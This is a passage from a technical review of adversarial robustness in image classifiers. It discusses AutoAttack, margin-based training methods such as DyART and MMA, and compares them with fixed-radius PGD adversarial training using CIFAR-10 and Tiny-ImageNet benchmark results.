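AutoAttack did not exist when Yan and colleagues published either paper. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced it because many defences had looked robust only under badly tuned attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

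1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of twice the radius, halves it when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, and tries to reach each of nine rival classes in turn.
3. Targeted FAB searches for the shortest perturbation towards each of nine rival classes. DyART uses another version of FAB in training.
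4. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three take 100 steps per run. The DLR loss, short for Difference of Logits Ratio, is designed to ignore the scale of the scores. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{f(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $f$ is the logit margin and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and two rivals score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it at −0.5. The input gradient of cross-entropy, by contrast, shrinks as the scores grow. Its factor $1-p$ is 0.13 for the original scores and about two billionths for the larger ones.

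Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* was zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. Across 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, average accuracy was 54.0% under APGD with cross-entropy and 48.5% under APGD with the DLR loss.

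Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test.

Researchers still use AutoAttack to evaluate robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls it a standard for evaluating robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead uses FGSM and PGD, because AutoAttack pushes nearly every model without robust training below 10% accuracy, which makes those models hard to tell apart. In two of the training setups the paper compares, robustness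 appeared to improve under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although these differences were not statistically significant.

### The 2025 component study

Brooks and colleagues tested which parts of DyART make it robust by adding its components to Elsayed and colleagues' one-step penalty, which they applied only at the input and only to the highest-scoring rival class. All their networks were VGG-16s, a convolutional architecture from 2014, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the table, "burn-in" means a period of ordinary training before the penalty starts, and "FAB" means that the distance found by the FAB attack replaces the linearized distance.

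From each search over training settings, Brooks and colleagues kept the network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE and the one with the highest accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Best under APGD-CE: unaltered | APGD-CE | AutoAttack | Best on unaltered images: unaltered | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
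| Linearized distance, hinge | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 | 87.62 | 13.17 | 0 |
| The same with burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 | 87.00 | 13.30 | 0 |
| Burn-in and exponential penalty, $\lambda = 25$ | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 | 87.07 | 9.22 | 0 |
| Burn-in and exponential penalty, $\lambda = 1000$ | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 | 87.51 | 47.38 | 0 |
| FAB distance | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 | 87.47 | 4.46 | 0 |
| FAB distance and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 | 86.86 | 2.80 | 0 |
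| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 | 84.89 | 18.77 | 0.01 |

An ordinary VGG-16 had 89.24% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under either attack. DyART was the only method to produce substantial robustness under AutoAttack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 percentage points. To isolate the effect of the loss function, Brooks and colleagues left out the weight averaging and 10 million synthetic training images that DyART usually uses.

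They draw four conclusions: burn-in helps, penalizing small margins more heavily helps, a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily help, and an accurate margin gradient helps greatly. The first three rest on differences in APGD-CE scores between networks that AutoAttack defeats almost completely. If adversarial examples within 8/255 exist for nearly every image, a network that scores 49% under APGD-CE is no more robust at that radius than one that scores 5%, because the higher score only means that the attack failed more often. The low scores with FAB might even mean that those networks had less gradient masking.

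Another problem with the evidence for the exponential penalty is that Brooks and colleagues got the large increase when they raised $\lambda$ to 1000, but did not try the hinge with a $\lambda$ that large. At $\lambda = 25$, the two penalties performed about equally. This is expected if Brooks and colleagues kept DyART's setting of $\alpha = 3$, because the exponential penalty then barely differs from a hinge.

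### Why the linearized versions failed

Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's advantage comes from its more accurate margin gradients. Their linearized versions use the stop-gradient shortcut, while DyART takes the gradient at the boundary point. This explanation fits the theory, but no two networks in the study differ only in how they compute this gradient. The closest pair is DyART and the version with FAB and the soft boundary, but DyART also has a burn-in, an exponential penalty, a larger $\lambda$ and no penalty on misclassified examples.

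DyART's second network also shows that the gradient formula isn't enough to make a network robust. It was trained with the same method but different settings, and its accuracy was 84.89% on unaltered images, 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The other DyART network's robustness must also depend on those settings.

The size of the scores may explain much of the gap between the two attacks. The shortcut wrongly rewards larger scores, which would weaken an attack on the cross-entropy loss, as in Croce and Hein's example. The other parts of AutoAttack depend less on that loss. Larger scores would also explain why the strongest linearized penalty, with $\lambda = 1000$, had the highest accuracy under APGD-CE while staying within two points of the ordinary network on unaltered images in one case. Dividing the scores by a constant and running APGD-CE again would test this explanation,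 but Brooks and colleagues don't report doing this or say which of AutoAttack's components succeeded.

Their selection method may have made gradient masking more likely. They used accuracy under PGD and APGD-CE to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, so a network could score well either because it was robust or because its gradients made the attacks fail. Selecting by accuracy under an attack with a scale-independent loss, such as DLR, would have reduced this risk.

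The study tests one architecture on one dataset, and its table includes no repeated runs. It therefore gives stronger evidence that one-step penalties can fail badly than it gives about which component prevents the failure. It also doesn't directly test *Deep Defense* or AMM, because it leaves out unrolled DeepFool regularizers with full second-order gradients. However, *Deep Defense*'s NIN fell to 51% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.01, and it would probably keep little of that under AutoAttack at three times the radius.

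## Comparison with fixed-radius adversarial training

Fixed-radius adversarial training is still the standard way to make image classifiers robust, and its training steps take about as long as steps with an unrolled DeepFool regularizer. The regularizer needs no preset radius and has usually improved accuracy on unaltered images, but networks trained with it withstood only very small perturbations. MMA training and DyART combine elements of both approaches, so they allow a more direct comparison. In one set of benchmarks, DyART slightly outperformed fixed-radius training but took about twice as long per step.

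### One training step of each method

Both methods start a training step by attacking the examples in the batch. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has flipped, while DeepFool stops at that point.

| | Fixed-radius training with PGD | Unrolled DeepFool regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the attack | highest loss within distance $\epsilon$ | shortest perturbation that flips the prediction |
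| Result used in training | a perturbed image | a distance |
| Loss | cross-entropy at the perturbed image | cross-entropy at the unaltered image, plus a penalty on the distance |
| What back-propagation covers | one ordinary pass, with the perturbed image held constant | every step of the attack |
| Settings to choose | $\epsilon$, and the number and size of PGD steps | $\lambda$, $c$, $d$ and the maximum number of DeepFool steps |

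In fixed-radius adversarial training, Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbed image constant when differentiating the loss. If PGD has found the unique worst input, the weight gradient of the maximum loss equals the ordinary weight gradient at that input. The theorem requires a set of allowed perturbations that doesn't depend on the weights, such as a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Ding and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to the margin, because the set of perturbations that flip the prediction changes with every update. Margin-based training therefore has to differentiate through the attack or use the gradient formula at the boundary point.

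Both methods give the largest gradients to examples near the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network's logit margin falls by 2 per unit of distance toward the boundary, and $\epsilon = 2$. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class at the perturbed input. The gradient of an exponential penalty with $c = 1$ is proportional to $e^{-\rho}$.

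| Margin | Logit margin at distance $\epsilon$ | Weight in fixed-radius training | Weight under the exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.6 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weights differ less than PGD's use of the same radius for every example might suggest. A more important difference is where training is meant to change the network. For the example with a margin of 0.2, PGD's input is ten times as far from the example as the boundary is. Raising the true class's score at that input may not move the boundary, whereas the regularizer directly uses the gradient of the estimated distance to the boundary.

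### Computation per step

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update takes one more of each, so training with $k$-step PGD needs $2k + 2$ passes per update. For the common choice of $k = 10$, that is 22 passes, 11 times as many as ordinary training. Two unrolled DeepFool steps with nine rival classes take 24 passes and three take 36, by the earlier count of $u(m+3)$. Dropping the second-order gradients would only reduce the three-step count to 30.

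Xu and colleagues timed one training step of several methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch.

| Training | Time per step (ms) | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 531 | 11.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 573 | 12.5 |
| DyART, 10 steps | 743 | 16 |
| DyART, 20 steps | 1,171 | 25 |

The measured time for PGD training is close to the count of 11. It is also within the 6- to 14-fold range that Yan and colleagues reported for AMM, although they used different networks and hardware. PGD training has a clearer advantage in memory because it can discard the record of each attack step before starting the next, while AMM took two to four times as much memory as ordinary training.

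A recent way of speeding up PGD is unlikely to change this comparison much. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows that PGD with a fixed step size often starts repeating the same few perturbations when it can't fool the network. Stopping at the first repetition saves up to 96% of the steps in a 1,000-step evaluation without changing the result. The paper suggests that adversarial training could benefit too. But even on the network where repetition started earliest, the first repetition took a median of 33 steps on images that resisted the attack, compared with the ten or so steps typically used in training.

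### MMA training: a radius for every example

MMA stands for Max-Margin Adversarial. Its objective is a perturbation regularizer with a hinge, applied to the set $\mathcal{T}$ of correctly classified examples, plus the ordinary loss on the set $\mathcal{F}$ of misclassified ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - \rho(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)$$

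The threshold $d_{\max}$ is the margin at which training stops pushing an example away from the boundary, and $\beta$ balances the two sums. Ding and colleagues don't minimize this expression directly. Lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation $\delta_i^*$ increases the margin, so they replace the hinge with the cross-entropy at that point:

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T},\; \rho(x_i) < d_{\max}} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i^*, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)$$

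This has the form of ordinary adversarial training, except that each example has its own radius, equal to its current margin. A training step works as follows:

1. Separate the correctly classified examples in the batch from the misclassified ones.
2. Attack each correctly classified example with PGD, using the margin found in the previous epoch as the radius.
3. Search along the line from the example through the perturbed input for the point where the prediction changes. Search inwards if PGD succeeded, and outwards, up to $1.05\,d_{\max}$, if it failed.
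4. Discard the boundary points that are farther away than $d_{\max}$.
5. Update the weights using the cross-entropy at the remaining boundary points and at the misclassified examples, plus the added loss on unperturbed examples.

With ten PGD steps and ten search steps, this takes about 34 passes if the network classifies every example correctly.

Ding and colleagues chose cross-entropy because the gradient of the logit margin was unstable in training. That gradient changes abruptly when a different rival class becomes the highest-scoring one. For the same reason, they search for the boundary with a smooth version of the logit margin, which is DyART's formula with $\beta = 1$. At this soft boundary, the true class has a probability of one half. With ten classes, its score there can exceed the highest rival's by up to $\log 9$, or about 2.2, compared with 0.44 for DyART's $\beta = 5$. MMA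 training can therefore stop well short of the exact boundary when many rivals have similar scores.

### When fixed-radius training increases the margin

Ding and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes what a fixed-radius update does to an example's margin. Let $c$ be the lowest logit margin within distance $\epsilon$ of the example before the update:

$$c = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} f(x + \delta)$$

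Let $\rho_c$ be the distance from the example to the nearest point where the logit margin is $c$ or less. With $c = 0$, this is the ordinary margin. The theorem assumes that the update raises the lowest logit margin within $\epsilon$ of the example above $c$. Then $\rho_c$ doesn't shrink.

Before the update, some point within $\epsilon$ has a logit margin of $c$, so $\rho_c$ is at most $\epsilon$. After the update, every point within $\epsilon$ has a logit margin above $c$, so the nearest point with a margin at or below $c$ is farther away than $\epsilon$. The update has therefore increased $\rho_c$.

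What this means for the margin depends on the radius:

- If $\epsilon$ equals the margin, then $c = 0$ and $\rho_c$ is the margin, so the margin grows.
- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, $c$ is positive. The logit margin falls to $c$ before it reaches zero, so $\rho_c$ is a lower bound on the margin, and this lower bound grows.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin, $c$ is negative. The nearest point at level $c$ is beyond the boundary, so only an upper bound on the margin grows.

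A one-dimensional case shows how little a bound can guarantee. Suppose the logit margin at distance $t$ from the example is $1 - t$, so the margin is 1. For each radius $\epsilon$, the table gives two possible updates that raise the logit margin at distance $\epsilon$ by the same amount.

| $\epsilon$ | Logit margin at $\epsilon$ | New function | New $\rho_c$ | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.1 | $1.1 - t$ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
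| 1 | 0 → 0.1 | $0.9 - 0.8t$ | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.6 | $1.1 - t$ | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.6 | $1.5 - 1.8t$ | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2 | −1 → −0.8 | $1.2 - t$ | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −1 → −0.8 | $0.6 - 0.7t$ | 2.29 | 0.86 |

With $\epsilon = 2$, the second update reduces the margin from 1 to 0.86 even though it lowers the training loss. Ding and colleagues highlight this case. But the margin can also shrink when $\epsilon$ is too small, as the second update for $\epsilon = 0.5$ shows. The margin then can't fall below $\epsilon$, so the example stays robust at the radius used in training. When $\epsilon$ is too large, the margin has no such lower bound, and the example may even become misclassified.

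The theorem assumes that the update succeeds. In practice, the update follows the average gradient of a batch, so it may raise the worst-case loss of some examples. PGD may also miss the worst input. For cross-entropy training, the result holds only approximately and uses the soft margin.

The theorem also does not show that a radius larger than the margin is harmful. At the start of training nearly all margins are close to zero, so any useful $\epsilon$ exceeds the margin of most examples, yet training at 8/255 works. Raising the true class's score at distance $\epsilon$ usually seems to raise it at the boundary too. This should become less reliable as the margin shrinks relative to $\epsilon$.

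### Experiments with MMA training

Ding and colleagues tracked the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images during MMA training with $d_{\max} = 3$ and PGD training with $\epsilon = 2.5$. They estimated the margins after every epoch with 1,000 steps of the DDN attack. After the last epoch, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with PGD training and 20.4% with MMA training. PGD training also pushed some margins above 2.5, so it enlarged margins that were already large while leaving many others near zero.

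This is an extreme test, because the radius of 2.5 is five times the usual $\ell_2$ radius for CIFAR-10. The images with tiny margins probably include misclassified images, because Ding and colleagues define the margin of a misclassified example as zero. If so, part of the difference is a difference in training accuracy.

The main comparison uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The number after each method's name is $\epsilon$ or $d_{\max}$ in units of 1/255, and the table shows accuracy in per cent at several attack radii in the same units.

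| Training | Unaltered | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| PGD-24, radius raised gradually | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 | 9.66 |
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA-20 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 | 3.25 |
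| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

PGD-24 learned almost nothing, since its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues raised the radius evenly from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, the same method trained successfully. This fits the theorem, because a small initial radius exceeds the margins of fewer examples. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the task at full radius is too hard for an untrained network.

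MMA training is much less sensitive to its threshold than PGD training is to its radius. Going from MMA-12 to MMA-32 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 4 points, while going from PGD-8 to PGD-16 lowers it by 16. The threshold only determines when training stops enlarging an example's margin. Few examples reach a margin of 32/255, so most continue to be trained at their current margins.

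MMA-32 and PGD-8 perform about equally at 8/255, and MMA-32 does better at larger radii. TRADES outperforms MMA-32 at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, with a lead of almost 6 points at 8/255. It does slightly worse than MMA-32 from 16/255 on. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so differences in architecture or training may have contributed to its lead.

On MNIST, the individual radii mattered less. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, PGD training failed at a radius of 0.45, but raising the radius gradually fixed this, and MMA training brought no further benefit. In the $\ell_2$ norm, MMA training kept higher accuracy on unaltered images. With $d_{\max} = 6$, accuracy was 97.7% and the average Carlini–Wagner distance was 2.76, compared with 91.8% and 2.53 for PGD-type training at $\epsilon = 4$. But some PGD-type networks were more robust at a radius of 3,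 with 44.5% accuracy compared with about 40% for MMA training.

### MMA training under stronger attacks

Ding and colleagues' evaluation was thorough for its time. They attacked each CIFAR-10 network with ten runs of 100-step PGD, and with the perturbed images that PGD had found for the other 31 networks in the $\ell_\infty$ comparison. Adding these transferred images lowered MMA-32's accuracy at 8/255 by a further 3 points. For a version trained without the added loss on unperturbed images, it lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. Direct PGD therefore missed many adversarial examples, especially for the second network, whose loss was flatter. A gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples where PGD had failed, and Ding and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely.

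Xu and colleagues later used AutoAttack to evaluate each method on a WideResNet-28-10. PGD training at 8/255 reached 53.2% accuracy at that radius, compared with 44.0% for MMA training. PGD training was also more accurate on unaltered images and at the other four radii, including 16/255, where MMA training should have had an advantage. In a second comparison with group normalization, PGD training was again more accurate at all five radii.

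MMA training roughly tied with PGD training in the original paper but clearly lost to it in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. AutoAttack may find adversarial examples that PGD misses, and the larger network and better training procedure may have helped PGD training more than MMA training. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, although they report tuning every method for accuracy at 8/255.

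### Margins that shrink during adversarial training

Xu and colleagues also ran their one-step experiment, in which PGD training moved the boundary closer to some vulnerable examples, on a second ResNet-18 that had already received adversarial training. They found each example's closest boundary point with 100 steps of FAB and used the boundary-gradient formula to calculate how fast the margin was changing.

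Among correctly classified examples with margins below 8/255, the margin was shrinking for 28.8% in the normally trained network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one. Xu and colleagues call this "conflicting dynamics" because the update was moving the boundary closer to some vulnerable examples in the same training batch.

All these examples had margins smaller than $\epsilon$, the case in which Theorem 3.1 guarantees only that an upper bound on the margin grows. But the fixed radius can't be the only cause, because a step of DyART also reduced some margins. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the radius and of averaging over a batch. An MMA step on the same batch would have helped separate them.

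Xu and colleagues tracked the share of vulnerable examples with shrinking margins through a whole training run with each method. The share declined with both methods but never reached zero, and it was consistently lower with DyART. Since a margin can shrink in one step and recover later, these shares don't directly measure how much the conflict reduces robustness.

### DyART's benchmark results

The final accuracies suggest that the drawback is small. The table shows accuracy in percent under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with radii in units of 1/255. AWP is a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

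| Training | Unaltered | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 78.33 | 70.82 | 53.92 | 35.24 | 20.40 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

At 8/255, DyART leads PGD training by 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4. The standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.2, so the lead over TRADES is real but small. TRADES does better at 12/255 and 16/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 2.6 points lower than DyART's.

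With other settings, DyART can also beat TRADES at the larger radii. With $\alpha = 5$, a cut-off of 20/255 and $\lambda = 1000$, DyART had higher accuracy on unaltered images and at all five radii. Its lead was only 0.1 points at the three smallest radii but 2 points at 16/255. Xu and colleagues list a dozen settings for DyART and only one for TRADES, which gave DyART more chances to score higher.

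On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART had the highest accuracy at every radius. At 8/255 it reached 18.0%, compared with 16.5% for PGD training and 17.8% for MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently. DyART also had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, at 49.7%, 1.6 points above PGD training.

These results show that training with a margin-based loss can match or slightly exceed good fixed-radius methods under a strong attack. With the 20 boundary-search steps used here, a DyART training step takes 2.2 times as long as a PGD one. Xu and colleagues don't test whether PGD training would match DyART given the same computation.

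### Settings and accuracy on unaltered images

The regularizer does not fully remove the need for a preset radius, since $c$ in *Deep Defense*, $d_{\max}$ in MMA training and the cut-off in DyART all set a length scale. DyART is also sensitive to the ordinary training that precedes its penalty. When Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for this initial training, DyART sometimes failed to train afterwards.

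Fixed-radius training is simpler to set up when the attack radius is known, as in a benchmark, because $\epsilon$ can be set to that radius. A method like MMA, whose results depend little on its threshold, is more useful when the size of the perturbations is unknown.

Accuracy on unaltered images looks like a stronger argument for the regularizer. AMM lowered the test error of every network that Yan and colleagues tried, while fixed-radius training usually raises it. Yan and colleagues make a similar comparison with MMA training. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, MMA-trained networks reached at most 89.4% accuracy, compared with about 95.8% for a normally trained network. They attribute this drop in accuracy to MMA's goal of maximizing the average margin.

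Another explanation is that MMA training requires much larger margins. In Ding and colleagues' results, accuracy on unaltered images falls steadily as $d_{\max}$ rises. DyART provides further evidence, because its penalty gives more weight to small margins, as Yan and colleagues recommend. When it reached about the same robustness as PGD training, it also had about the same accuracy on unaltered images, 85.55% against 85.65%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from training for robustness at 8/255, whichever method is used. Yan and colleagues did not compare AMM with PGD training at a radius as small as AMM's margins, which would be a fairer test.

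### Fixed-radius training in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench* maintains the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It evaluates networks with AutoAttack and invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated a network's robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, published from 2018 to 2024, and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255.

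The two leading networks in a 2024 version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard both used adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images, and neither penalized the norm of a perturbation. They had 71.07% and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and about 93% on unaltered images.

Adding 10 million synthetic images also raised DyART's accuracy, to 63.89% at 8/255 and 93.69% on unaltered images. It is still about 7 points behind the leaders at 8/255, but it used a smaller network and a fifth as many synthetic images. Xu and colleagues also did no further tuning for this experiment because of limited computing resources. Researchers have scaled up fixed-radius training much further, so the gap doesn't show which training method is better.

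Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 of RobustBench's top-performing networks with up to 1,000 steps of PGD per image. None of the 12 was trained with a perturbation regularizer. On ImageNet, a large Swin transformer correctly classified 78% of unaltered images and 59% under attack at 4/255. For comparison, the FGSM perturbations that fooled the *Deep Defense* ResNet-18 averaged about a fourteenth of 4/255. The transformer is also far larger and newer, so the training method explains only part of this difference.

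Recent papers also treat adversarial training as the standard. Doldo and colleagues call it a state-of-the-art defence, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, traces the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark at 8/255 to Mądry and colleagues' PGD training.

Fixed-radius training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD, whose robust test accuracy jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and falls significantly in later epochs. Xu and colleagues also saw some robust overfitting with DyART, which is margin-based. For their benchmark results, they limited it by stopping early based on accuracy under PGD on 1,024 validation images.
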